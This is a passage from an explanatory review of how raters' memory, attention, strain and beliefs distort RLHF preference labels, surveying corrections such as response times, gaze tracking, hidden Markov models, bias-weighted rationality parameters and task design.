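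All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the hypothesis on real preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF raters. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge that direct evidence about preference raters is limited. The formulas also assume that the reward model fits each pair exactly and that training finds the best possible policy. A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, which could dilute the bias or spread it to other responses.

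Specifically, they predict that strained raters favour responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally. This is plausible, but a company could also train its model to be warm on purpose, so a warm chatbot isn't evidence of strained raters.

The argument also reveals a weakness in a common test of reward models, which checks whether they predict labels kept out of training. If the same raters gave those labels in the same conditions, the labels contain the same shift, so a reward model that has learned the bias scores better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that an AI system trained on such labels could pass the bias on if developers use it to judge another model's responses.

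### Habits and random slips

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) explains why Boltzmann rationality handles consistent errors badly. In the paper's example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the best. Boltzmann rationality treats each day's choice as a separate draw, so if the designer already knows the reward, the prediction for the fifth day is still B, just as it was before the four walks.

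Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person chooses a whole policy, with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return), and then follows it. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but four walks along A are now strong evidence that the person's policy favours A, so the model predicts A on the fifth day.

Suppose a rater sees four pairs of equally good responses and chooses the longer one each time. Boltzmann rationality still gives a 50% chance that they choose the longer one in a fifth such pair. A designer who initially considered every rate of choosing the longer response equally likely would put the chance at five in six.

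In *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the model predicted real players' actions much better than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model that imitates people and needs far more human data. It adapted to a player's habits within a single game of less than three minutes.

In those tests, the researchers gave the model the players' goal. In reward learning, the model has to infer the goal, and four walks along route A could then mean that the person likes A's scenery. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that a more accurate model of behaviour will also improve reward inference, but the *Overcooked* tests covered only prediction and cooperation.

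Whether a habit averages out depends on how many raters share it. Suppose each rater's habits shift their preference rate in a random direction, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten raters, the overall rate will typically be off by about 3 points, even if each rater gives a million labels. Recruiting more raters would reduce this error, but it wouldn't reduce an error that all raters make because their memories are small.

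### How accurate does the human model have to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the human model leads to a small error in the learned reward. They studied learning from demonstrations, where the designer picks the reward that makes the person's actions most likely. They measured the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the real person's behaviour, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

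Even a slightly wrong assumption about the rater can, in the worst case, make the learned reward badly wrong. For any assumed human model and any dataset of continuous actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the designer assumes but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person behaves as expected unless the parameter is below 0.001, in which case they give a billion times the expected weight to a tiny range around the number that happens to be in the dataset. That number is then overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, but the designer can't infer this because their model of the person leaves out the exception.

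Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely, because the quirk would have to match the observed actions exactly. The theorem is also about continuous actions, whereas a rater comparing two responses usually has two or three options.

Their more encouraging result requires the likelihood to be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence.

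The shift from 50% to 53% gives a check on this bound. The KL divergence is 0.0018 and c is about 0.25 near even odds, so the squared error in the reward is at most about 0.0144. The error itself is then at most about 0.12, which matches the value calculated directly from the Bradley–Terry formula.

The bound is much less reassuring when the rater forgets. If a rater always forgets a step, changing that step's reward doesn't change the probability of any label. The likelihood is then flat in that direction, so no positive c exists and the bound doesn't apply. The condition can fail even without forgetting, as it does in a simple navigation task from Hong and colleagues.

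In their experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. One set of simulated people crossed a grid with lava, a small reward along the way and a larger one of unknown size at the goal. Some underestimated the chance of moving in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the human model, measured by KL divergence.

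The researchers then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players as a group, treated it as the true human policy, and tried to infer the position of the landing pad. Their estimate improved as they mixed more of this policy into the assumed human model.

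This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The designer had to infer only one number, and each change to the human model moved it directly towards the real behaviour. A designer who replaces perfect memory with decaying memory could make the model less accurate if the rater remembers peaks.

### Which mistakes are harmless?

A large error in the human model can also be harmless if it doesn't affect what the robot should do. Skalse and Abate (2022) give a general test for this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call two reward functions equivalent if, for example, they rank every policy in the same order. The test applies if the assumed human model, when correct, would recover a reward equivalent to the true one. A wrong model is then harmless exactly when the person's real behaviour matches what the model would predict for some reward equivalent to their true one.

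For example, an attention multiplier that is the same for every pair only rescales the learned rewards, so ignoring it is harmless by this test, but ignoring a rater's bias towards longer responses can change the ranking.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank policies in the same order only if they differ in some combination of three ways:

- One multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
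- One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.
- One adds potential shaping, which gives each situation a value, adds that value (after discounting) when the robot enters the situation, and subtracts it when the robot leaves.

Potential shaping can describe feedback about progress. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −1 for every step away, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The praise and punishment cancel on any round trip, so the robot gains nothing from it. But if the trainer praises steps towards the goal and ignores steps away, and a designer treats this feedback as the reward, the robot can collect praise forever by walking back and forth.

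A harmless mistake can be hard to recognise, as the example of the rater who remembers only the second of two steps shows. Suppose that *a* is worth 1 more than *b* in either position, that the rater assumes the forgotten step was equally likely to be *a* or *b*, and that the designer wrongly assumes the rater remembers both steps. The table shows what the designer would learn from equal numbers of labels for every pair of different items.

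| Designer's assumption about the reward | Value of *a* over *b* in the first step | Value of *a* over *b* in the second step |
|---|---|---|
| A step's value can depend on its position | 0 | 1 |
| A step has the same value in either position | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Target reward | 1 | 1 |

The flexible model fits the labels perfectly but gives the robot no reason to start with *a*. The simpler model fits badly, predicting that the rater will choose *aa* over *ba* 62% of the time when the rater has no preference between them. Yet it ranks the items correctly, because its values are the true ones multiplied by 0.48. Skalse and Abate's test doesn't cover this second case, because it requires an assumed model that can reproduce the labels exactly.

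A mistake that preserves the ranking can still make the robot choose wrongly when the designer adds a separately measured penalty. With a learned value of 0.48, the robot would refuse the energy penalty of 0.5 from the earlier example, although it should accept it.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how much error a wrong model of the human causes in the learned reward. Their distance between reward functions ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when both functions rank policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

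They also criticise Hong and colleagues for using the ordinary distance between rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a large distance but leaves the ranking unchanged, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close but lead to opposite actions. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which doesn't exist in most real cases, and don't establish when strong log-concavity holds.

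The two sets of results are compatible because a small error can still reverse a ranking. How much that matters depends partly on how strongly the designer optimises the learned reward. If the true difference between two responses is −0.01 and the designer infers +0.01, then with a penalty strength of 0.1 the error multiplies the odds of the worse response by only 1.22. Without a penalty, the best policy under the learned reward would always choose the worse response. It would lose only 0.01 of true reward each time, but that adds up to 10 over 1,000 similar choices.

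### When a bias reveals more

A designer who knows a rater's bias may learn more about the reward from that rater than from an unbiased one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight types of bias, such as optimism, short-sightedness and caring mainly about the best moment of an experience. The designer knew the type and strength of the bias and tried to work out which of 64 possible rewards the person had. With enough data, seven of the eight types, at some strength, revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

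This can happen because people with different preferences may behave identically when they are rational. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of how much they valued speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and otherwise merged.

Chan and colleagues measured the designer's uncertainty about four possible sets of preferences. It started at log 4, or 1.39. Watching the driver with the longer horizon reduced it only to 1.38, while watching the short-sighted driver reduced it to 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four possibilities down to two.

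Even random errors can help reward learning. A Boltzmann rater chooses the better option more often as the difference in reward grows, so the rater's choice rates show how large the difference is. A perfectly rational rater's choices show only which option is better.

Forgetting could be useful in a similar way. Suppose a rater never makes random errors and compares two recordings, each with one good event and one uneventful step. The first recording starts with event *a*, and the second ends with event *b*. A rater with perfect memory chooses the first recording if *a* is worth more than *b*, but a rater whose memory halves the weight of the earlier step chooses it only if *a* is worth more than twice as much as *b*. If the designer knows about the halving, they can learn something from that choice about the size of the difference as well as its direction.

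The advantage depends on modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the designer's conclusions were sometimes further from the truth than their initial beliefs. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they never considered a larger one further away. A designer who assumes the person compared the two will conclude that the distant reward isn't worth much more.

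Recordings C and D from the earlier example have the same problem. C is worth 2 more than D, but the rater whose memory halves at each step prefers D 73% of the time. A designer who assumes the rater has perfect memory will conclude that D is better by 1. This is worse than having no labels, which would leave the designer undecided.

An approximate model was often enough to avoid the worst mistakes. Assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength usually beat assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. This suggests that designers should try to model forgetting even if they can't estimate its rate precisely. But the evidence comes entirely from simulated people whose biases the researchers chose, and it concerns how people plan actions, not how they remember items.

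### What raters believe about the AI

Designers can also misunderstand what a rater is judging. In the usual model, the label depends on what happened in the recording. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that the label also depends on how capable the rater thinks the trained AI will be.

Suppose one recording shows a car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer, safer road. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes should prefer the safer road, even though the car didn't fall in either recording. Both raters want the car to arrive quickly and undamaged. A designer who ignores their beliefs will infer that the first values speed more and the second values caution more.

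Dandekar and colleagues argue that, when judging, a rater should keep in mind the best policy that training can realistically produce, which may not be perfect. They consider a simple setting where the rater makes no random errors and training follows every preference. They prove that if the rater misjudges the long-term value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With an error of 0.5 and a γ of 0.9, the loss is at most 5.

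They then tested wrong beliefs in a simulated grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the simulated rater's assumption about that share could be wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Share of random moves the rater assumed | Real share: 0% | Real share: 10% | Real share: 30% | Real share: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
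| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the agent made half its moves at random, a rater who expected perfect control taught it to walk too close to the cliff. But in the same column, assuming 10% random moves led to a lower return than assuming none, even though 10% was closer to the truth.

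The researchers also tested whether beliefs affect real people's preferences. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of recordings of legal driving, with one recording in each pair faster and the other more cautious.

The analysis included 46 people per group after attention checks and balancing. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes would have the more cautious average 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. The group that saw no video didn't differ reliably from either of the others.

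This is fairly direct evidence that something a rater saw earlier can change their preferences between the same recordings. In bounded-memory terms, the video changed the memory state participants were in when they made the comparisons, much as the dog's earlier behaviour did in the virtual dog experiment.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers analysed only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence, and they dropped 113 of the 259 participants after attention and quality checks. They also asked the two video groups which skills the car should learn, which may have drawn more attention to its abilities than ordinary rating work would.

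Participants who saw the crashes later described the car's abilities less favourably, as expected if the video had changed their beliefs. But watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general. Showing another group a crash by an unrelated car would help separate these explanations. If that group also preferred cautious driving, a designer who corrected only for beliefs about the AI would still infer the wrong reward.

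## How can a rater's state be measured, corrected or kept steady?

One label contains almost no information about the state of the rater who gave it. A designer who wants to correct for that state needs more data, such as how long the rater took, where they looked, what they chose before and after, or another judge's opinion of the label. Designers can also arrange the work so that the rater's state varies less or does less harm.

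### Response times

Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues (2017) in which the researchers knew exactly how much better one option was than the other. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. One bar could be closer by up to three levels, or the two could be tied.

People differed a lot in their sensitivity to the same difference. For each extra level of difference, the log odds of choosing the better bar rose by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a difference of one level, the first would be right 61% of the time and the second 94%. These slopes are attention multipliers in Xing's equation, although they also reflect eyesight and effort.

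Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. The design was symmetric, so people were about equally likely to choose the left bar whatever the size of the difference. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest difference, and each carried 0.035 bits about the size. That is far more than a choice carried, but a designer would still need at least 29 response times to settle one yes-or-no question about size.

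The drift-diffusion model, which comes from psychology, explains why easy choices are fast. A person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary at +a, where they choose A, or at −a, where they choose B. On average, the evidence moves at a rate μ, called the drift, which equals the difference in reward. The model gives

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

mean decision time = (a / μ) × tanh(aμ),

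or a² when μ is zero. The choice formula is Bradley–Terry with every difference multiplied by 2a. The table shows what happens when a is 1.

| Difference in reward (μ) | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

A designer would need hundreds of choices to tell the last two rows apart, but their decision times differ by almost a third. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Each skip is the same choice, but a quicker one suggests stronger dislike.

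The paper's method counts a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and uses the fact that

average choice / average decision time = μ / a.

It calculates this ratio for each pair and fits a linear reward to the ratios. In simulations based on three real datasets of choices and response times, this method identified the best option more reliably than using choices alone. Response times helped mainly when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when they were weak. However, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated new choices from it, so the tests measure how well the method works when the model is right.

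### What response times can and can't separate

Response times can separate a hurried rater from a cautious one. Suppose two raters each choose A 73% of the time, one with a boundary of 1 and a drift of 0.5, the other with a boundary of 0.5 and a drift of 1. The first, more cautious rater takes four times as long on average (0.92 against 0.23). The designer can use the choice rate and mean time together to work out that the hurried rater sees a difference twice as large.

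Xing argues that designers can also use response time to tell a near-tie from a large difference that raters can't see. The drift-diffusion model gives a reason to doubt this. In the two medical comparisons from the discussion of attention, a small difference in tone was easy to see and a large difference in dosage was mostly hidden. If inattention slows the accumulation of evidence, the drift is the true difference times the attention multiplier, and this product is 0.1 in both cases. The two comparisons would then produce matching response times as well as matching labels. The response times would differ only if the hidden difference also changed how much evidence raters waited for before answering, for example because they didn't realise there was anything to check.

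Response times can help when raters disagree with each other. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that comparisons alone can't always reveal which option is better on average, because they may not show how strongly each rater prefers it. For example, the 40% of raters who prefer B could prefer it by 1 point or by 5. In a drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, those raters would take 0.76 units of time on average if they preferred B by 1 point, and 0.20 if they preferred it by 5. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to recover a mixed population's average preference from choices and response times, even without knowing which rater gave which label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to new raters' preferences from labels alone, but can if it also has response times that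 follow the drift-diffusion model.

### Making timing data less fragile

Dividing by the average time works badly when the designer can't estimate that time well. In most preference datasets, few pairs get enough labels for a reliable average, so a model has to predict the time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, make the method less sensitive to errors in that prediction. It has three steps:

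1. Fit a rough reward difference, r₀, from the choices alone.
2. Predict the average decision time, t, for each pair. The designer can train a separate model to do this or put r₀ into the drift-diffusion formula.
3. Choose the final reward difference, r, to minimise the average of (Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)², where Y is the choice (+1 or −1) and T is the time the rater took.

The middle term uses the rough reward, r₀, to compensate for an error in the predicted time. Suppose the true difference is 1, so the average choice and the average time are both 0.76. If the designer predicts a time 10% too short, dividing the average choice by the predicted time gives 1.11. If r₀ is also 10% too low, the three-step method gives 1.01, because the two 10% errors multiply to an error of about 1%. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

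The formulas of Sawarni and colleagues also imply that using response times reduces the number of labels needed. For a single pair with a difference of 2, measuring the difference to the same precision takes about 7 times as many labels without response times as with them. The ratio is 34 for a difference of 3, but only 1.2 for a difference of 0.5. The researchers report that their method also outperformed choice-only fitting in a partly simulated test on preferences between images.

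Response times are harder to interpret for text because reading takes time whether or not the decision is difficult. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a difficult query. At 240 words a minute, reading an extra 100 words takes 25 seconds, about 30 times the difference in response time between ties and the easiest choices in the bar experiment. Designers of image tasks often treat the time before a decision begins as constant, but Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on the text in language tasks.

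The model can also overestimate the strength of a preference when a rater answers hastily. Suppose a rater glances at the responses and picks the longer one 80% of the time, taking an average of 0.2 time units. The ratio of choice to time is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.2, or 3, so the method infers a very strong preference for length. A careful rater with a true difference of 1 gets a ratio of only 1. The 2024 paper on linear bandits acknowledges that crowdsourced response times may be unreliable because people's focus varies, and suggests using eye-tracking to filter them.

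Recording response times is cheap, though standard preference datasets for language models don't include them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) collected judgements from 21 people on 100 items in each of two datasets and logged how they used the page. After the researchers removed pauses longer than 30 seconds, the median time per item was 47 to 48 seconds. The logs cost nothing extra but helped least in predicting each person's judgements. Recordings of people explaining their reasoning afterwards helped most, but were by far the most expensive to collect.

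### Gaze and reading

Gaze shows what a rater was looking at during their response time. In the bar experiment, each extra second that people looked at one bar instead of the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing that bar to 71%. In Xing's equation, gaze acts like a default term, because it shifts the choice even when the true difference stays the same.

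The shift doesn't prove that looking at a bar made people choose it, since people may look at whatever they have already started to prefer. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), gaze predicted which of two AI-generated images people preferred 68% of the time, but the predictive pattern appeared only about one second before they answered, which adds to this doubt. The paper calls it premature to replace labels with gaze, and suggests using gaze to estimate confidence so that uncertain labels get less weight.

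Eye-tracking is expensive, and *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that most preference datasets have no recorded gaze. GazeReward, the method introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), therefore uses artificial gaze data. A separate model takes the response and predicts one to five gaze features for each word or part of a word, such as how long a typical reader would look at it. The reward model receives these features along with the text and trains on the usual preference comparisons.

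The predicted gaze in GazeReward may help a reward model learn which words people tend to notice. But the prediction depends only on the text, so it is the same for a rater who read every word and one who skipped the last paragraph. GazeReward therefore can't correct for an individual rater's state, even if it predicts labels well.

Tracking mouse movements is a cheaper way to record what a particular rater read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an interface that does this as people read a prompt and two responses. If a rater never reached the paragraph with the dangerous dose, the designer knows that the rater's label is not evidence about that dose. But the paper notes that people can reasonably decide before reading everything when, for example, one response is far too long.

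Some methods also require these signals after the reward model is trained. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye movements as an input to the reward model. The paper acknowledges that users would have to view new responses in every round of training, whereas an ordinary reward model can score new responses by itself.

### Inferring the state from a run of labels

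Most datasets contain no gaze or timing data, but a rater's other labels can provide evidence about their state. In a hidden Markov model, the rater is always in one of a few states, each with its own label rule, and occasionally switches between them. Ashwood and colleagues (2022) fitted such models to choices by mice and people in perceptual tasks. The mice alternated between an engaged state, in which they relied on what they saw, and states in which they favoured one side. Each state typically lasted tens to hundreds of trials.

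Suppose an engaged rater picks the better response 90% of the time and a disengaged one picks at random. The rater has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one item to the next, and the designer starts out 90% sure that they are engaged. The standard algorithm works as follows:

1. After each label, use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the rater is engaged. One wrong answer lowers it from 90% to 64%.
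2. Before the next item, allow for a possible switch. The 64% becomes 63%. A second wrong answer then lowers it to 25%, and a third to 7%.
3. At the end of the session, work backwards through the labels so that later answers also count as evidence about earlier states.
4. Use these probabilities to re-estimate the label rules and the switching rate, then repeat from the first step until the estimates stop changing.

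When fitting the reward, the designer weights each label according to the probability that the rater was engaged. If that probability is 7%, the label has almost no effect.

The algorithm needs a record of who gave each label and in what order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that timestamps are often available in preference data, but rater IDs are less reliable, and records of breaks, workload and earlier items are usually missing. Without IDs, the designer can't reconstruct any one rater's sequence of labels.

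The example also assumes that the designer knows which response is better. Otherwise, the algorithm has to estimate the reward and the rater's state together, and a run of hard items may look like a loss of concentration. If the three items had been near-ties that even an engaged rater gets right only 55% of the time, three wrong answers would have lowered the probability that the rater was engaged only to 79%. Giving each rater the items in a different random order helps by making a long run of hard ones unlikely.

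In this basic model, the rater's state changes at random, regardless of what they read. The model can represent a rater whose attention wanders, but not one who becomes stricter after reading an excellent response. To represent that effect, the probability of switching states has to depend on the item, as it does in the update rule of a bounded-memory policy.

What the rater wants can also change. Basu and colleagues (2019) modelled a person as having several reward functions, one for each mode they might be in, with rules for moving between modes. A designer should discount the labels of a disengaged rater and keep those of a rater whose preferences have really changed, but the labels alone may not show which of these happened.

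### Correcting scores for what came before

When people score items one at a time, they have little to compare the first ones with. Wang and Pananjady studied this problem in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022). In a simple version of the idea, the rater scores each item by its rank among the items seen so far.

Suppose four responses arrive in the order worst, second best, best, third best. The rater has no basis for judging the first, so they give it 50 out of 100. The next two are each the best so far and get 67 and 75. The last ranks third out of four and gets 40. If the designer sorts the responses by score, the worst ranks above the third best.

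The designer recovers the correct order by turning each score back into a rank and inserting the response at that place in the list. A score of 67 for the second response means it was better than the first, and a score of 75 for the third means it was better than both. A score of 40 for the fourth means it was better than one response and worse than two, so it goes just above the worst.

The correction needs the full sequence of items the rater saw, including any the designer later dropped from the dataset. It also assumes that the rater remembers how all the earlier items compared. If they remember only the last two, the fourth response gets the lowest possible rank, and the correction puts it in the wrong place. Before relying on this method, a designer would have to estimate how many earlier items the rater compares each new one with.

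### Giving some labels less weight

Another approach keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives each rater their own rationality parameter. This can matter a lot if raters vary as much as the people who judged the bars. For small differences, one label from the most sensitive person gives about as much information as 36 from the least sensitive, because information grows with the square of the slope.

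To estimate these parameters, the designer needs raters to judge some of the same items. If one rater splits evenly on pairs where others mostly agree, that rater is probably less sensitive, and the even split doesn't mean the pairs are close. Only the parameters' relative sizes can be estimated, because doubling every parameter and halving every reward predicts the same labels. A single parameter per rater also misses changes during a session and can't correct for a rater's consistent preference for longer responses.

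Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set the parameter separately for each label. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that the rater's choice shows a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

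Suppose three raters choose B because of a bias and one correctly chooses A. With β fixed at 1, the best-fitting reward is 1.1 higher for B than for A. If the judge gives each biased choice a D of 0.8 and the correct one a D of 0.2, the correct choice outweighs the three biased ones, and the reward is 2.6 higher for A than for B.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases. In one famous example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although this is impossible. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer. They then trained language models on these raters' labels. On the larger dataset of about 29,000 questions, the original model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the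 time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers after training with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers after training with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three-quarters of the labels were biased, other fixed values of β and random values did no better than a β of 1. On a smaller dataset, the adjusted model got 49.2% right after training on the same mixture of labels, compared with about 10% for the alternatives. It scored 8.3 points higher than the original model, but this difference wasn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

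These are large improvements, but the questions have known correct answers and the labels came from a simulation. The method also doesn't measure a rater's state. The judge is given only the prompt, the responses and the choice, so it gives a choice the same weight whether the rater was fresh or exhausted. In effect, the designer trusts raters more when the judge approves of their choices. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model reinterpret what people say they prefer.

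### When the judge shares the bias

The method depends heavily on how accurately the judge identifies the biased answer. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, training with an adjusted β raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

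Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores, which lowered its accuracy from 83% to 57%. By their measure, the adjustment still did slightly more good than harm. But random noise is a mild test, because it makes the judge overrate some biased answers and underrate others, while a judge that shares the raters' bias makes the same mistake every time.

In the example with three biased raters, suppose the judge shares their bias and reverses the two scores. Each biased choice then gets a β of 0.95, and the correct one gets 0.05. The best-fitting reward puts B ahead by 4.9, compared with 1.1 when β was fixed, so the correction makes the error more than four times as large. The designer would see only that the judge agrees with most of the raters.

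This is a realistic concern, because language models learn from human text and preferences, and Horter and colleagues cite evidence that the models pick up human biases this way. On the larger dataset, they checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each type of bias and reversed its scores where it was systematically wrong. They also chose θ and k by testing how well they separated correct answers from biased ones. These steps solve the problem when the designer knows the bias and has some correct answers, but they wouldn't help with a bias that nobody has thought to look for.

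### Arranging the work

A designer can prevent some of these problems by changing how raters receive items. Each change helps to separate particular explanations for a label.

| Change | What it helps to separate | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Random order for each rater | A better response from one that always follows a poor one | How much earlier items affect individual labels |
| Hidden repeats | A change in the rater from a change in the items | Whether the rater remembered their earlier answer |
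| Anchor items with agreed values | A stricter rater from worse responses | Whether the rater treats other items the same way |
| Breaks at random times | The effect of working without rest from the effect of harder items | Which part of the break helped |
| Shorter segments | Early steps the rater forgot from ones that didn't matter to them | The value of steps that depend on each other |

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) shows how a project can build in such checks. Fifteen experts judged paintings one at a time and in pairs. Each expert saw 10 paintings and 30 pairs twice, with at least 5 other paintings or 10 other pairs in between. The researchers also checked whether each expert's choices formed cycles.

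At the experts' median speed of 21 to 28 seconds per pair, the minimum gap of ten pairs lasts about four minutes, so an expert could easily have recognised a repeat that came back that soon. Repeats that close together also can't reveal a change from one week to the next. The check for cycles would detect random choices but not a steady bias, since an expert who always preferred the brighter painting would pass it.

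Checks can also interfere with each other. The experts had to look at each pair for at least 10 seconds before answering, which discouraged careless clicking. But an expert who decided after 4 seconds and one who decided after 9 could both submit at 10, so the rule hid some of the timing differences that indicate strong preferences.

Anchor items can separate attention from defaults. Suppose a rater compares two equally good responses and picks the longer one 60% of the time. The log odds of that choice, about 0.4, are the default term. On another pair, the longer response is better by 2 and the rater picks it 80% of the time, so the log odds are about 1.4. Subtracting the default leaves 1.0 for a quality difference of 2, so the attention multiplier is about 0.5. These values apply to other pairs only if raters find those pairs equally easy to judge. To learn how raters respond to hidden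 faults, the designer has to include anchors that contain them.

Shorter segments help when raters forget. The rater whose memory halves at each step valued recording C at 1.5 and recording D at 2.5, although C was better. If the designer cuts each recording in half, the rater scores the two parts of C at 2 and 1, and those of D at 0 and 2.5. The totals are 3 for C and 2.5 for D, so C now ranks higher. However, the rater does twice as many tasks and can't judge whether the robot needed a key from the first half to open a door in the second.

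Marking the text is another way to help raters remember. In the study where comparing two responses took 419 seconds, raters who also highlighted and judged passages took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. If a rater marks a passage as bad but still prefers that response, the designer knows the rater noticed the fault. If the rater doesn't mark it, they may have missed it or not minded it.

### Why more raters aren't enough

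Recruiting more raters averages out their individual habits but not any shift they share, such as when tiredness makes long responses seem worse to all of them.

In *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They found that reliable comparisons of AI models usually needed more than ten raters per item. Adding raters helps to capture disagreement between them, but to detect a shift they all share, the designer needs raters who work under different conditions, or anchor items whose values come from another source.

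### Auditing for strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for the preference they suspect in strained raters, for responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for such responses grows as they see more upsetting material.
- Models trained on their labels show the pattern most strongly when users are distressed or lonely, and least when they ask neutral questions.
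- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models spend more of a response on comfort and less on suggesting what to do.
- When a prompt falls between a request for support and a safety risk, affected models tend to offer support instead of a standard refusal.

The audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and ambiguous safety risks. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features of the answers, such as how early the first comforting sentence appears. One measure adds one to the number of comforting sentences and one to the number of redirecting sentences, then divides the first total by the second. An answer with five comforting sentences and one redirecting sentence, such as a suggestion to seek help, scores 3, while an answer with two of each scores 1.

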